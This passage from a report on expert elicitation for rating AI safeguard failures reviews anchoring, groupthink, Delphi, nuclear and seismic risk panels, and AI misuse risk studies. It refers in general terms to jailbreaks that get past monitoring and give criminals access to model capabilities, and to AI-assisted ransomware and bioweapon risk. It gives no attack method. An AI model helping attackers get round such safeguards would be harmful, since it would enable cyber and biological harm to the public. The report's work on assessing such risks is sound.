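The average individual error falls by about 40%, but the panel's answer is no better. The true value, which was well inside the experts' range, is now almost outside it. Lorenz and colleagues measured the error of the group's combined answer, while Gürçay and colleagues' main tests compare individuals' errors. This difference could explain much of the disagreement. A severity panel should care more about the group's error because it reports a combined answer.

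Some of the Zurich students also gave answers extreme enough to distort the mean. Lorenz and colleagues asked them for Switzerland's population density, which was 184 people per square kilometre. The median first estimate was 130, but a few huge guesses raised the mean to 2,644. In the rounds where students saw only an average, that average was the mean, so the feedback was often far too high.

Other experiments suggest that the first exchange of estimates improves accuracy the most. In the online experiment reported in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, participants in groups of six judged proportions and then saw the others' estimates. The median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after one exchange, but only to 9.8 after another. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) found similar improvements in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information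 on social influence*, whether people saw all the estimates or only their average.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that the effect of social influence on a group's accuracy depended on the combination of its members' first estimates and how far influence was concentrated in a few people. An influential member can correct a group whose other members share a mistake, or mislead a group that would otherwise have done well. The organisers of a severity panel usually can't tell in advance which will happen.

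The evidence on experts is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious colleagues, and several studies of grant panels in which disagreement fell sharply after discussion. But a randomised trial at a large machine-learning conference found no evidence of herding in reviewers' discussions. Experts often move towards one another in these studies, but research proposals have no known true score, so the studies can't show whether the experts become more accurate.

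### Groupthink

The American psychologist Irving Janis introduced groupthink in 1971 to explain disastrous government decisions. He argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop examining their plans critically, especially when they are under stress, have no methodical procedure and have a leader who pushes one option. His original cases were the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the escalation of the Korean War, the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation in Vietnam, and he later added the Watergate cover-up. He contrasted these failures with the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

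These cases can't test the theory well, because Janis chose them knowing how they had ended and used them to develop it. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed later studies of historical cases and 11 laboratory studies. The results differ for each of the supposed causes:

| Supposed cause | Laboratory evidence in Esser's review |
|---|---|
| A close-knit group | Weak or none; in some experiments, members of close-knit groups held back their doubts less |
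| A leader who pushes an option | Fairly consistent support |
| No methodical procedure | Some support |
| Isolation from outsiders | One study, with mixed results |

Esser also cites an analysis of nine experiments that found no overall link between how close-knit a group was and how good its decisions were. This is a serious problem for Janis's theory, because he considered closeness the most important cause of groupthink.

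The evidence on leaders is more useful for severity panels. In a 1985 experiment by Carrie Leana, groups with directive leaders proposed and discussed fewer solutions than groups whose leaders encouraged participation. When a leader stated a preferred solution early, the group tended to accept it, but its members agreed with it less in private. A private second estimate would probably have revealed these doubts, which a show of hands would have missed.

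Later evidence has been less favorable to the full theory of groupthink. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) describes a 2000 experiment in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions on people playing roles in a decision exercise. The results significantly supported two predictions and significantly contradicted seven. Ramon Aldag, a critic of the theory since the 1990s, argues that people keep using it because it makes a good story. But Janis meant the theory to apply under severe stress and high stakes, which role-playing can't easily reproduce, so such experiments can cast doubt on the general theory but are weaker evidence against groupthink in a real crisis.

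Organisers of a severity panel therefore have reason to stop the chair, the developer or a government official from announcing a preferred rating before the others have given theirs. They have little reason to avoid experts who know and like one another.

### Delphi, ordinary meetings and simple averages

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with other ways of combining judgments.

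| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical groups, whose separate estimates researchers simply combine | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary discussion groups | 5 | 1 | 2 |

If each study without a tie were a coin toss, Delphi would beat a simple average in at least 12 out of 14 studies about once in 150 times, and ordinary meetings in at least five out of six about once in nine. The evidence for its advantage over a simple average is therefore stronger. Counting wins also treats small and large improvements the same. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods, so there is little reason to insist on it over IDEA, for example.

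They also warn that the typical laboratory version differs from the original method in important ways, which makes the results hard to apply to real panels, where experts may have weeks to study a problem and explain their reasons. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with the review, adds that few studies had tested Delphi's accuracy and that many of those omitted relevant details of their procedures.

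The reasons experts exchange may matter more than the numbers. Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1974 experiment by Roger Best in which a Delphi group that saw both statistics and reasons was more accurate than one that saw statistics alone. They also cite a 2005 study by Rowe, Wright and McColl, in which feedback in either form improved accuracy over no feedback. These results support including reasons, but they are weak evidence of how much reasons add.

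Gürçay and colleagues tested discussion followed by private re-estimation, which is also the core of IDEA. University of Pennsylvania undergraduates answered 16 factual questions. Some worked alone and answered each question twice. The others gave a first estimate alone, then spent 90 seconds in an online chat with a group of 8 to 10 people, where they could see everyone's estimates and confidence ratings. They then gave a second estimate privately.

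Students who joined discussions improved significantly on three-quarters of the questions, whether the researchers paid them for their own accuracy or the group's, while students who worked alone did not improve on any. For example, the median error on the height of the world's tallest building fell from 2,093 to 948 feet under group payment. But the median error on the percentage of Americans who have a pet rose from 23 to 25 percentage points under individual payment.

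The group improved partly because, on most questions, the people with the most accurate first estimates changed them less than the others did, while those with the least accurate ones changed them more. The most accurate person's first estimate still beat the group's second answer almost every time, though nobody could have identified that person without knowing the true answer. Unlike in Zurich, the students' confidence did not rise consistently.

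The experiment can't show that the discussion itself caused the gain, because the students in the chat also saw one another's numbers. A better test would have one group see only numbers, another see numbers with written reasons and a third hold a discussion, then compare both individual and group errors.

Laboratory tasks like these probably understate what experts can gain from discussion. Students guessing the height of a building have little evidence to share, but one member of a severity panel may know how a jailbreak avoids monitoring while another knows which criminals would use it. The tasks probably also understate the pressure on a panel. The Zurich students were anonymous and had no employer with an interest in the answer, whereas a panel member might have to disagree with a client or a future employer. These experiments don't show which difference matters more.

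### Showing a panel the developer's rating

None of these experiments asked people to rate a safeguard failure, but the judges in some of them were in a position close to that of a panel that sees a developer's own rating first. The prosecutor's demand, like the developer's rating, is a number from an interested party on the same scale as the decision. If panel members' judgments also shifted by a third of any change in the developer's rating, a developer who rated a finding three levels lower could lower the panel's average judgment by about one level. This is only a rough guide to how large the effect might be.

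Adding more experts would not remove the bias from a shared anchor. Suppose ten experts estimate how many attacks in 100 would get past monitoring. Each makes an independent error of about 10 points, and seeing the developer's low figure lowers every estimate by 5 points. Averaging reduces the independent error to about 3 points (10 divided by the square root of 10) but leaves the 5-point bias unchanged. The shared anchor may also bring the estimates closer together, so a biased panel could look more reliable than an unbiased one.

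Cooke's performance weighting might not detect this either. If experts answer the seed questions without seeing a developer's estimate, their scores can't reflect how strongly they react to one. Organisers who plan to show the panel a developer's estimate should include real developer estimates with some of the seed questions.

Showing panel members an opposing number to counter an anchor, such as a rating from the researcher who found the jailbreak, might balance the panel's average but split its members into two groups. In *Combined anchoring* (2021), an experiment with 475 German law students, both the prosecution's and the defence's recommendations influenced sentences, and their order made no difference. The results fitted best with each number influencing different people. If that happened on a panel, disagreement caused by the two anchors would look like disagreement about the evidence.

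Englich cites research in which limits on damages acted as anchors and increased the awards. A minimum score can probably lower ratings in the same way, which is a further problem with provisional scores that reviewers may raise but not lower, as in Anthropic's draft scale. Reviewers who would have chosen CJS-4 on their own might choose CJS-3 after seeing a provisional CJS-2.

The raise-only rule itself pushes ratings the other way, since reviewers can correct a score that is too low but not one that is too high. Suppose the correct level is always 2:

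| Provisional level | Average final level if reviewers correct every low score | Average final level if anchoring stops half the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3, equally often | 2.33 | 2.17 |
| Always 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

When the first graders make honest mistakes in both directions, the rule makes ratings too high on average, and anchoring partly hides this. If a developer always grades low, the rule helps only when reviewers are willing to raise the score, and anchoring makes them less willing.

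The simplest precaution is for panel members to give private estimates before they see any rating. They still need the developer's evidence, such as test logs and comparisons with other models, but somebody should first remove the proposed severity level from it. Once members have submitted their estimates, the organisers can reveal the developer's rating and the reasons for it, allow discussion and collect a second round of private estimates. They should keep both sets so that outsiders can see how much the estimates changed after the rating was revealed and whether members gave reasons for the changes.

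A panel could also measure anchoring directly. For each of twenty past findings, the organisers would give every member the same evidence from the developer but show the developer's rating to only a randomly chosen half. The rating would add little information beyond that evidence, so a consistent difference between the two halves' estimates would mostly reflect anchoring.

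## What happened when nuclear regulators relied on expert panels

Most people in these experiments had no stake in the questions they answered. But nuclear regulators have used expert judgment since the 1970s for estimates that affect how companies build power plants and how closely those plants are examined. The worst accidents are too rare for regulators to rely on counts of past cases, so they faced much the same problem as a severity panel. They also left a detailed record of what went wrong.

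### The Reactor Safety Study and its error bounds

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 a year for each reactor. Experience could not confirm this figure, because by 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years, without a core melt. Even if the true rate had been 1 in 100 a year, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing no core melts in that time, so experience could confidently rule out only rates at least 200 times the study's estimate.

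The analysts, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, therefore built their estimate from parts. They used event trees, which start from a fault and follow what might happen next, and fault trees, which start from a failure and trace its possible causes. Where they had no failure records or workable models, they relied on engineers' opinions.

The study was controversial, and letters from Congressman Morris Udall led to an outside review, according to NRC (1979). The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the seven reviewers, who included past critics and defenders of the study and people who had stayed out of the argument. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but the error bounds "greatly understated". They could not tell whether the probabilities themselves were too high or too low.

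One reason was that a single cause can disable several safety systems at once. Suppose each of two backup generators fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If every failure comes from a flood or maintenance mistake that disables both, they fail together once in 100 attempts. An analyst without data on shared causes could defend any figure between those two. Lewis and colleagues also blamed scarce data and, in places, plainly wrong statistical methods.

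Other errors made the estimates too pessimistic. The study did not account for operators improvising during an accident, as they had during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and it often used cautious values for uncertain quantities. The reviewers could not tell which errors were larger. The uncertainty of the estimates was the main point in dispute, but the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US power industry's research body, replied in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the results were probably quite pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

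The reviewers accepted subjective probabilities in principle. They pointed out that final racetrack odds, which are the subjective estimates of experienced people, match the results remarkably well over the long run. But bettors learn the result of every race within minutes, while the engineers estimating the chance of a core melt had never seen one in a commercial reactor.

Lewis and colleagues advised the NRC to use the method mainly to compare accidents, and generally to avoid absolute probabilities where data were thin. The study had found that small coolant leaks and human errors contributed heavily to the risk, and the reviewers complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later, a stuck valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania let coolant escape, the operators misread the problem,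 and about half the core melted. One accident can't validate the study's ranking, but this was the kind of accident the ranking had emphasized, even though nobody could defend the study's error bounds.

### NUREG-1150 and its formal panels

The NRC's next major study, NUREG-1150, covered five American plants and appeared in final form in 1990. Critics of an earlier draft had objected to how it used expert opinion, so the analysts adopted a formal ten-step procedure.

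The regulators asked panels to estimate only those quantities in the risk model that could change its results and that experiments and computer models had not settled. Some concerned unusual equipment failures that could lead to core damage. Others concerned what would happen afterwards, such as how far the pressure would rise inside the containment (the strong building around the reactor), how much pressure the building could withstand and how much radioactive material would escape.

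The organisers chose experts with differing views and trained them to state probabilities and recognise common biases. The experts studied written descriptions of the questions, prepared their own analyses and discussed them with the panel. Each expert then gave an interviewer a separate judgment. Analysts averaged the experts' probability distributions with equal weights and ran the risk model many times, drawing different values from the distributions on each run. This produced a range of possible risks for each plant, which addressed Lewis's main complaint much better than a single estimate with narrow bounds.

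The procedure used many people besides the experts, including specialists who wrote the questions, conducted the interviews and documented the reasoning. The analysts who ran the panels on core damage called the procedure time-consuming and expensive, though they judged the results better than those in the draft. The NRC expected to use the study's results in its policy on severe accidents, so it also appointed a special committee in June 1989 to review the whole study.

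The organisers did not score the experts on seed questions, so nobody could tell whether the panels' well-documented ranges were too narrow, as experts' ranges usually are.

### Two earthquake studies of the same plants

Seismic hazard is the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. To estimate it, analysts need to know where earthquakes start, how often each size occurs and how strongly each would shake the site. Large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, so experts can interpret the same short record very differently.

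In 1982 the US Geological Survey advised the NRC to assess the likelihood of large earthquakes along the eastern seaboard. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to study the eastern plants and recommended that the power industry do its own study, which the utilities paid EPRI to carry out. Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* and *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, by Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), describe how the two studies organised their experts differently.

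| | Livermore | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 69 | 56 |
| Where and how often earthquakes occur | 11 experts, each working alone | 6 teams of geoscientists |
| How strongly the ground shakes | 5 experts, each supplying or weighting several models | One group of analysts, who weighted three models |

The results appeared in 1989. At most sites Livermore's mean hazard was much higher than EPRI's, although the medians were far closer. The difference had policy implications and caused what Budnitz and colleagues call "considerable consternation".

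As with the starfish estimates, one very high answer can pull the mean far above the median. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100,000, and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the fifth expert's answer raises the mean to about 1 in 4,800, or 21 times the median.

The influence of one of the five experts on Livermore's ground-shaking panel worried analysts, so they calculated hazards both with and without that expert's models. DOE (1992) compared the two versions for the Savannah River Site, a nuclear weapons plant in South Carolina. Livermore had paired each of the 11 earthquake experts with each of the five shaking experts, so that one expert's models entered 11 of the 55 combinations. EPRI's analysts chose the shaking models themselves, so no individual expert was guaranteed a share of the result.

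Livermore's attempt to repair its study provides the best evidence that one person did not cause the whole gap. In 1992 and 1993 the laboratory questioned its experts again, this time in interviews. At a peak acceleration of 0.2g, a fifth of the acceleration of gravity, the revised mean hazard was 5 to 30 times lower, which brought it closer to EPRI's. New judgments about how often earthquakes happen lowered the mean by a factor of about 5, and new judgments about shaking lowered it by a factor that ranged from 1 to 10 across sites. The fifth expert could therefore have mattered a lot at some sites and hardly at all at others, and most of the remaining reduction came from a different panel.

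### How the wording of a question raised the mean

The earthquake experts' preferred estimates hardly changed in the second round, but their uncertainty shrank. In the 1980s Livermore had asked them for the two numbers in a standard formula:

log N = a − b × m

Here N is the number of earthquakes expected at magnitude m, a sets the overall rate, and b determines how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get larger. The experts gave separate uncertainties for a and b.

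Asking experts about a and b separately can produce combinations that no expert would accept after seeing what they imply. If an expert lowers b by 0.1 and leaves a alone, the expected number of magnitude-7 earthquakes rises fivefold and that of magnitude-4 earthquakes rises 2.5-fold. Small earthquakes are common enough that a 2.5-fold error might well show up in the records. To keep the magnitude-4 rate where it was, the expert must also lower a by 0.4, and then the magnitude-7 rate only doubles. In the second round, Livermore asked directly for the number of earthquakes at two magnitudes and checked the answers against the historical record.

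Excess uncertainty raises the mean even when nobody's central estimate changes. In an invented example, hazard estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the 85th percentile is 10 times the median, the mean is about 12 times the median. If the 85th percentile is 4 times the median, the mean is about 2.4 times the median. Narrowing the range therefore lowers the mean by a factor of nearly 5.

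Sobel reports that all the earthquake experts were more comfortable with the new approach. But the interviewers had begun by explaining what was wrong with the earlier method, so the experts knew their old ranges had caused trouble. They may have narrowed their ranges partly to give a more acceptable answer.

Both problems could affect a severity panel, since severity is expected harm, which is a mean. Reporting the median would make the panel's answer more stable, but if there really is a one-in-five chance that the alarmed expert is right, a regulator should want the answer to reflect that chance.

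### What the revision changed for the plants

The NRC had used Livermore's 1989 results to help decide how thoroughly each eastern plant had to review its earthquake risk. *A Proposed Approach to Seismic Scope Re-Assessment* (Sewell, 1994) proposed moving 18 plants to a lighter category of review after the revision. The estimated hazard had generally fallen at all the sites, but the pattern of differences between sites had barely changed. As with the Reactor Safety Study, the comparisons were more robust than the absolute numbers.

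A severity panel might likewise be better at judging which of two jailbreaks is worse than how bad either one is. That would help more with triage than with deciding whether to withdraw a model.

Expert estimates rose again after the gap between the studies narrowed, so the smaller gap did not prove that either was right. According to the NRC's *Issue 199*, preliminary work in 2004 suggested that, for 29 eastern and central sites, the yearly chance of shaking beyond what the plants were designed for was six or seven times the NRC's earlier reference value, mainly because of new modelling of ground motion. The earlier value was a median, so this rise doesn't directly reverse the fall in Livermore's means.

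### The seismic committee's procedure

In early 1993, while Livermore was still revising its study, the NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, made up of Budnitz and six colleagues. Some sponsors wanted the committee to resolve the differences between the two studies. The committee chose to write a better procedure instead, and reported in 1997 that nobody had found a "completely satisfactory explanation" for the differences.

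The committee concluded that procedure had caused more trouble than earthquake science. Its members had not examined the old studies closely enough to prove this, but Livermore's revision supports the conclusion, because asking better questions removed much of the gap. They found that earlier organisers had spread responsibility too widely, allowed too little debate between experts and often decided on equal weights in advance. In some studies, giving equal weight to one indefensibly high estimate had let it dominate the result, which nobody thought represented the field.

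Their remedy was to make one person or a small team, the technical facilitator/integrator, responsible for both the discussion and the final distribution. For estimates of ground shaking, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. A specialist reviews the available data in a paper for all participants.
2. At a workshop, supporters of each method explain it, and the group settles on a list of test earthquakes of various sizes and distances.
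3. The supporters run their models on the same list, and the organisers show the results in a common format.
4. The experts, who must now evaluate all the models and not defend their own, give estimates, debate them at a second workshop and revise them.
5. Each expert advises the integrator on what distribution would represent the views of the whole scientific community.
6. The integrator combines the answers, and reviewers who have followed the work from early on check the process.

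The fifth step changes what the experts have to agree on. In the committee's trial workshops, experts disagreed about which single model to use, but they gave remarkably similar answers when they had to divide weight among the models. One participant called it "astonishing how much everyone now agrees". Experts who would never accept a rival's model may still agree to give it a 20% weight.

The integrator still aims to weight the experts equally, but has to check that they have seen the same evidence, are equally credible and fairly represent the field. If an expert still holds an extreme view that data and logic do not support, the integrator may give it less weight. This deals with the problem of Livermore's fifth expert, but it relies on the integrator's judgment, whereas the classical model would use test scores. An integrator could not settle a dispute like the one over Fable 5 if one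 side distrusted them.

The procedure also aims to represent what informed scientists believe, and they may be wrong. In AI, it is also unclear who counts as informed. A panel drawn mostly from developers' security teams might give a very different distribution from one drawn from intelligence agencies, and the integrator would have to choose the mix of experts before anyone gave an estimate.

The committee defined four levels of study and reserved the full panel for the highest, which was meant for the most complex issues. At the lower levels, a technical integrator evaluates the evidence and consults specialists as needed, which costs less but gives less confidence in the result. Analysts have since used the committee's approach beyond eastern plants. USGS (2009) draws lessons from several projects, including studies of volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site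 in Nevada, and earthquake hazard at Swiss nuclear plants.

### The joint study of accident consequences

In the 1990s, the European Commission and the NRC jointly studied the uncertainty in models of what happens after a reactor releases radioactive material. Separate expert panels considered how the material spreads through the air and settles, how it moves through the food chain, what doses people receive and how those doses affect their health.

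The organisers built on the procedure from NUREG-1150, but they asked experts about quantities that somebody could in principle measure. The computer models contained many parameters with no direct physical meaning, such as the coefficients in a formula for how a plume widens. The experts estimated quantities such as the concentration of a substance at a certain distance downwind in given weather. Analysts then found parameter values that would make the models reproduce the experts' answers. An expert could therefore contribute without knowing the model or believing in it.

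Because the questions were measurable, organisers could also apply the classical model. Scientists had released harmless tracers into the air and recorded where they went, so organisers could use unpublished results as seed questions and compare performance weights with equal weights. Seed questions are much harder to find for cancers that appear decades after exposure. Researchers later included several of the panels in the data they used to validate the classical model.

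A severity panel could copy this approach by asking experts, "Of 100 people with basic programming skills who receive these instructions, how many would get the jailbreak working within a day?" Testers could later run a small version of that experiment to score the experts, whereas nobody could check an answer to "How easy is this jailbreak to weaponize, from 0 to 3?"

### What an AI panel would share and what it would lack

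Nuclear panels mostly filled gaps in models whose structure engineers already understood. The engineers knew which pipes fed which pumps, and the laws of physics limited what could happen after a failure. Even the earthquake experts, who disagreed about maps and formulas, agreed that the hazard depends on how often earthquakes occur and how strongly they shake the site.

| Feature | Nuclear panels | A panel on AI safeguard failures |
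|---|---|---|
| Worst outcomes | Too rare to count | Too rare to count |
| Parties with a stake | Utilities and the regulator | Developers and governments |
| Structure of the system | Mostly known from engineering designs | Partly known for the safeguards, poorly known for the model |
| Failures of the parts | Long records for common equipment | Test results, with few records of real misuse |
| Source of the danger | Mainly accidents and natural events | Often people who adapt to the safeguards |
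| Speed of change | Plants run for decades | Models and attackers' tools change within months |

Engineers design a reactor part by part, but developers train an AI model without specifying its internal workings, so, as Touzet and colleagues point out, they have no complete blueprint of its logic. An expert panel on AI would often have to judge which routes to harm exist as well as how likely each one is. The earthquake studies are the closest nuclear comparison, because the experts had to choose among rival models as well as estimate their inputs. In those studies, two competent groups produced very different mean estimates.

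Adversaries make the task harder still, because a criminal who learns that one filter is weak will concentrate on it, whereas a weak wall at a nuclear plant does not make an earthquake more likely. A panel's estimate of how often a jailbreak gets past monitoring could be correct this week and badly wrong next month, after attackers have learned from their failures.

The NRC still uses expert panels where data are sparse or a problem is too complex to model accurately. Xing and Morrow draw on three pilot projects for their advice in *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*. But Budnitz and colleagues expected the design stage alone to take several months for a full panel on earthquake ground shaking. Even a standing AI panel could not prepare evidence about a jailbreak before anyone had found it.

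## Expert panels that have estimated AI risks

Since early 2025, several groups have run expert panels on harm from AI. They asked about imagined situations, such as a model that can solve a certain hacking puzzle, rather than real findings that needed urgent rating, so speed was not a problem. The most relevant panels come from SaferAI (an AI risk management non-profit), the Forecasting Research Institute, and a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

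### From hacking puzzles to malware

SaferAI began with a small pilot on what an AI test score implies about real attacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used Cybench, a test of 40 hacking puzzles. Human teams had already competed on these puzzles, so the fastest team's time on each one roughly measures its difficulty.

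The researchers imagined a criminal group that sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, gets into its systems, installs malware, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. Their risk model multiplies the number of such groups, the attempts each makes in a year, the chances of success at three stages, and the loss from a successful attack. The panel estimated only the chance that a group whose phishing had worked would then manage to develop and deploy malware. The organisers told the panel that professional forecasters in a separate study had estimated this chance at 25% without AI.

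The experts considered five puzzles, which had taken the fastest teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve. For each one, they assumed it was the hardest puzzle a model could solve and estimated the criminals' chance of success with that model's help. They followed the IDEA protocol in a two-hour online workshop, with 15 minutes for each puzzle: 7.5 to read the material and make an estimate, 5 to discuss it and 2.5 to revise it.

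The best models of the time could reliably solve most puzzles that the fastest team had solved within about half an hour. The experts disagreed widely, but as a panel they estimated that these models would raise the criminals' chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

Only 11 of the 20 experts SaferAI invited to produce these figures accepted, and only seven answered every question. In conversations after the workshop, the organisers found that two experts had misread the question, so they excluded those answers. IDEA's discussion stage is meant to catch such mistakes, but five minutes of discussion was evidently too short to do so.

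Anchoring may also have affected the results. Everyone saw the 25% baseline and then worked through puzzles of increasing difficulty, so an expert who knew little about malware could have produced a plausible series of estimates by adding a few points each time. The estimated effect of the models then available was only 5 to 10 points, small enough for anchoring to matter.

The pilot's main limitation for rating safeguard failures is that the experts assumed the criminals had full use of the model's abilities, through a jailbreak or a stolen copy. Murray and colleagues split the chance of success into the chance of getting this access and the chance of succeeding with it. The panel estimated only the chance of succeeding with access, but a safeguard failure mainly changes the chance of getting it.

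### Nine experts and one ransomware scenario

SaferAI then built nine complete risk models, covering attacks that range from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports estimates from a human panel for one of these models and from experts simulated by a language model for the other eight. The human panel considered a scenario in which moderately skilled criminal groups break into small businesses through a flaw in internet-facing software, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom.

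SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The ransomware model has ten factors, and the experts had to estimate each at five levels of AI ability, which makes 50 estimates per round. The levels came from Cybench and from BountyBench, a test built from real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. To reduce the work, the organisers left out steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time. Each estimate consisted of IDEA's four numbers and a written reason. The experts made their first estimates in their own time, met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, and then estimated again.

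A panel like this produces hundreds of separate ranges. Murray and colleagues combine them through Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random values from the experts' ranges many times over. One run works like this:

1. The computer picks one of the nine experts at random.
2. It draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges.
3. It multiplies together the chances of completing each step of the attack, since an attack fails if any step fails.
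4. It multiplies the result by the number of groups, the attacks each group attempts in a year and the loss per successful attack.

The answer is one possible figure for yearly damage, and many runs together produce a full distribution. Two runs with invented values might look like this:

| | Run based on one expert | Run based on another |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 200 |
| Attacks per group each year | 20 | 40 |
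| Chance that an attack succeeds | 12% | 15% |
| Loss per successful attack | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Damage per year | $60 million | $1.2 billion |

The second figure is 20 times the first. The chance of success accounts for a factor of only 1.25, and the counts and the loss together account for a factor of 16.

To draw random values, the computer needs a complete curve for each estimate. For counts and losses, Murray and colleagues fit a curve whose mean is

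mean = (a + 4m + b)/6

where m is the expert's best guess, and a and b are the ends of the curve that best matches the expert's range. If the best guess is 50 groups and the curve runs from 20 to 500, the mean is 120. One generous upper limit has more than doubled the expected number of groups, although the expert still thinks that 50 is the likeliest.

Drawing every value in a run from the same expert also affects the estimated damage. Suppose one expert thinks that AI changes nothing, while another thinks that it triples the number of groups, the attacks per group, the chance of success and the loss. If each run uses one expert, damage is unchanged in half the runs and 81 times as high in the other half, which averages to 41 times as high. If the computer instead chose an expert at random for each factor, every factor would double on average, and average damage would be 16 times as high.

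SaferAI's choice is better, because people who expect AI to help attackers in one way tend to expect it to help in others, and mixing their answers would hide that. But it lets one alarmed expert pull up the mean, as in Livermore's earthquake study. The human panel's distribution for total damage was so skewed that its mean was above the middle half of the results.

### Why counts and losses divided the experts

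The experts disagreed much more about the number of groups, the number of attacks and the size of losses than about the chances of success. Disagreement about the counts and losses also grew as the imagined AI became more capable, while disagreement about the chances of success stayed about the same.

Murray and colleagues point out that part of the explanation is arithmetic. A probability can't exceed 100%, so a step that already works 60% of the time can improve by at most two-thirds. The number of criminal groups has no such limit, so one expert might expect it to grow by 10% while another expects it to grow tenfold.

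The evidence on counts and losses is also worse. Criminals don't disclose how many of them there are or how often they fail. Victims often keep attacks quiet to protect their reputations, and published figures for the same statistic can differ widely. A model's performance on a hacking puzzle is better evidence of whether it can help with a technical step than of whether more people will take up ransomware. The disputed quantities correspond to N, k and L in the earlier formula for added harm, so a panel rating a jailbreak would probably face the same disagreement.

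The experts' stated ranges were not a reliable guide to how much to trust them. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as people who know that informed colleagues disagree with them arguably should. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38. This measures how far experts allowed for disagreement; the organisers could not measure accuracy because they had no seed questions. One expert gave a figure a third as high as the no-AI baseline, which they seem to have overlooked. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

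Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Much of the baseline data is sparse and several years old, and no records connect an AI model's test score with the success of real attacks. The risk models include better AI for attackers but leave out improvements in defence. Criminals also change their methods. The ransomware group Clop, for example, became known for stealing and encrypting data but now increasingly just steals it.

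Experts who give a range around an average may also fail to allow for rare disasters, which could make up much of the expected loss. The other eight risk models have the added weakness of relying on simulated experts, which are still experimental.

SaferAI considers the results more useful for comparisons, such as which kinds of attack AI helps most. Reviewers of the reactor and earthquake studies took a similar view of those studies' results. SaferAI also hopes that publishing every estimate will let critics identify where they disagree.

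The longer-term aim is a risk model that supports claims such as 90% confidence that an AI model with a certain test score will cause over $1 billion of expected damage a year. SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that numerical forecasts are easier to prove wrong than words like "significant". If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but yearly losses barely change, somebody can investigate why. The paper acknowledges that there is not yet enough data on harm traceable to AI to validate such models.

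SaferAI's models could help rate a safeguard failure if they included access. Like the pilot, they assume that attackers have already got past the safeguards, but the December report suggests adding a factor for the chance that they do. In a simple version,

added damage per year = rise in the share of attackers with access × (damage if all had access − damage if none did)

The risk model might predict damage of $1 billion a year if no attackers have access to the AI's abilities and $1.5 billion if they all do. A jailbreak that raised the share with access from 20% to 50% would then add $150 million a year. SaferAI's panel estimated quantities that determine the two damage figures, but nobody asked it about the share. That share would also have to count attackers who can already get equivalent help from a rival AI model, and the dispute in June 2026 was over this comparison with rival models.

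### Biological risk with and without safeguards

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of AI-enabled biological weapons and how much safeguards would reduce it. Over three-quarters of the experts had doctorates, and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the results (LLM stands for large language model).

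The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then estimated it again assuming AI had reached various levels of ability, and with various protections in place.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
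| The same, with AI safeguards and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The protections in the last row included measures against jailbreaks and a requirement that the most capable models stay proprietary, so that nobody could download them and remove the safeguards. Major economies would also require companies that make custom DNA and similar molecules to check their customers and look for suspicious orders.

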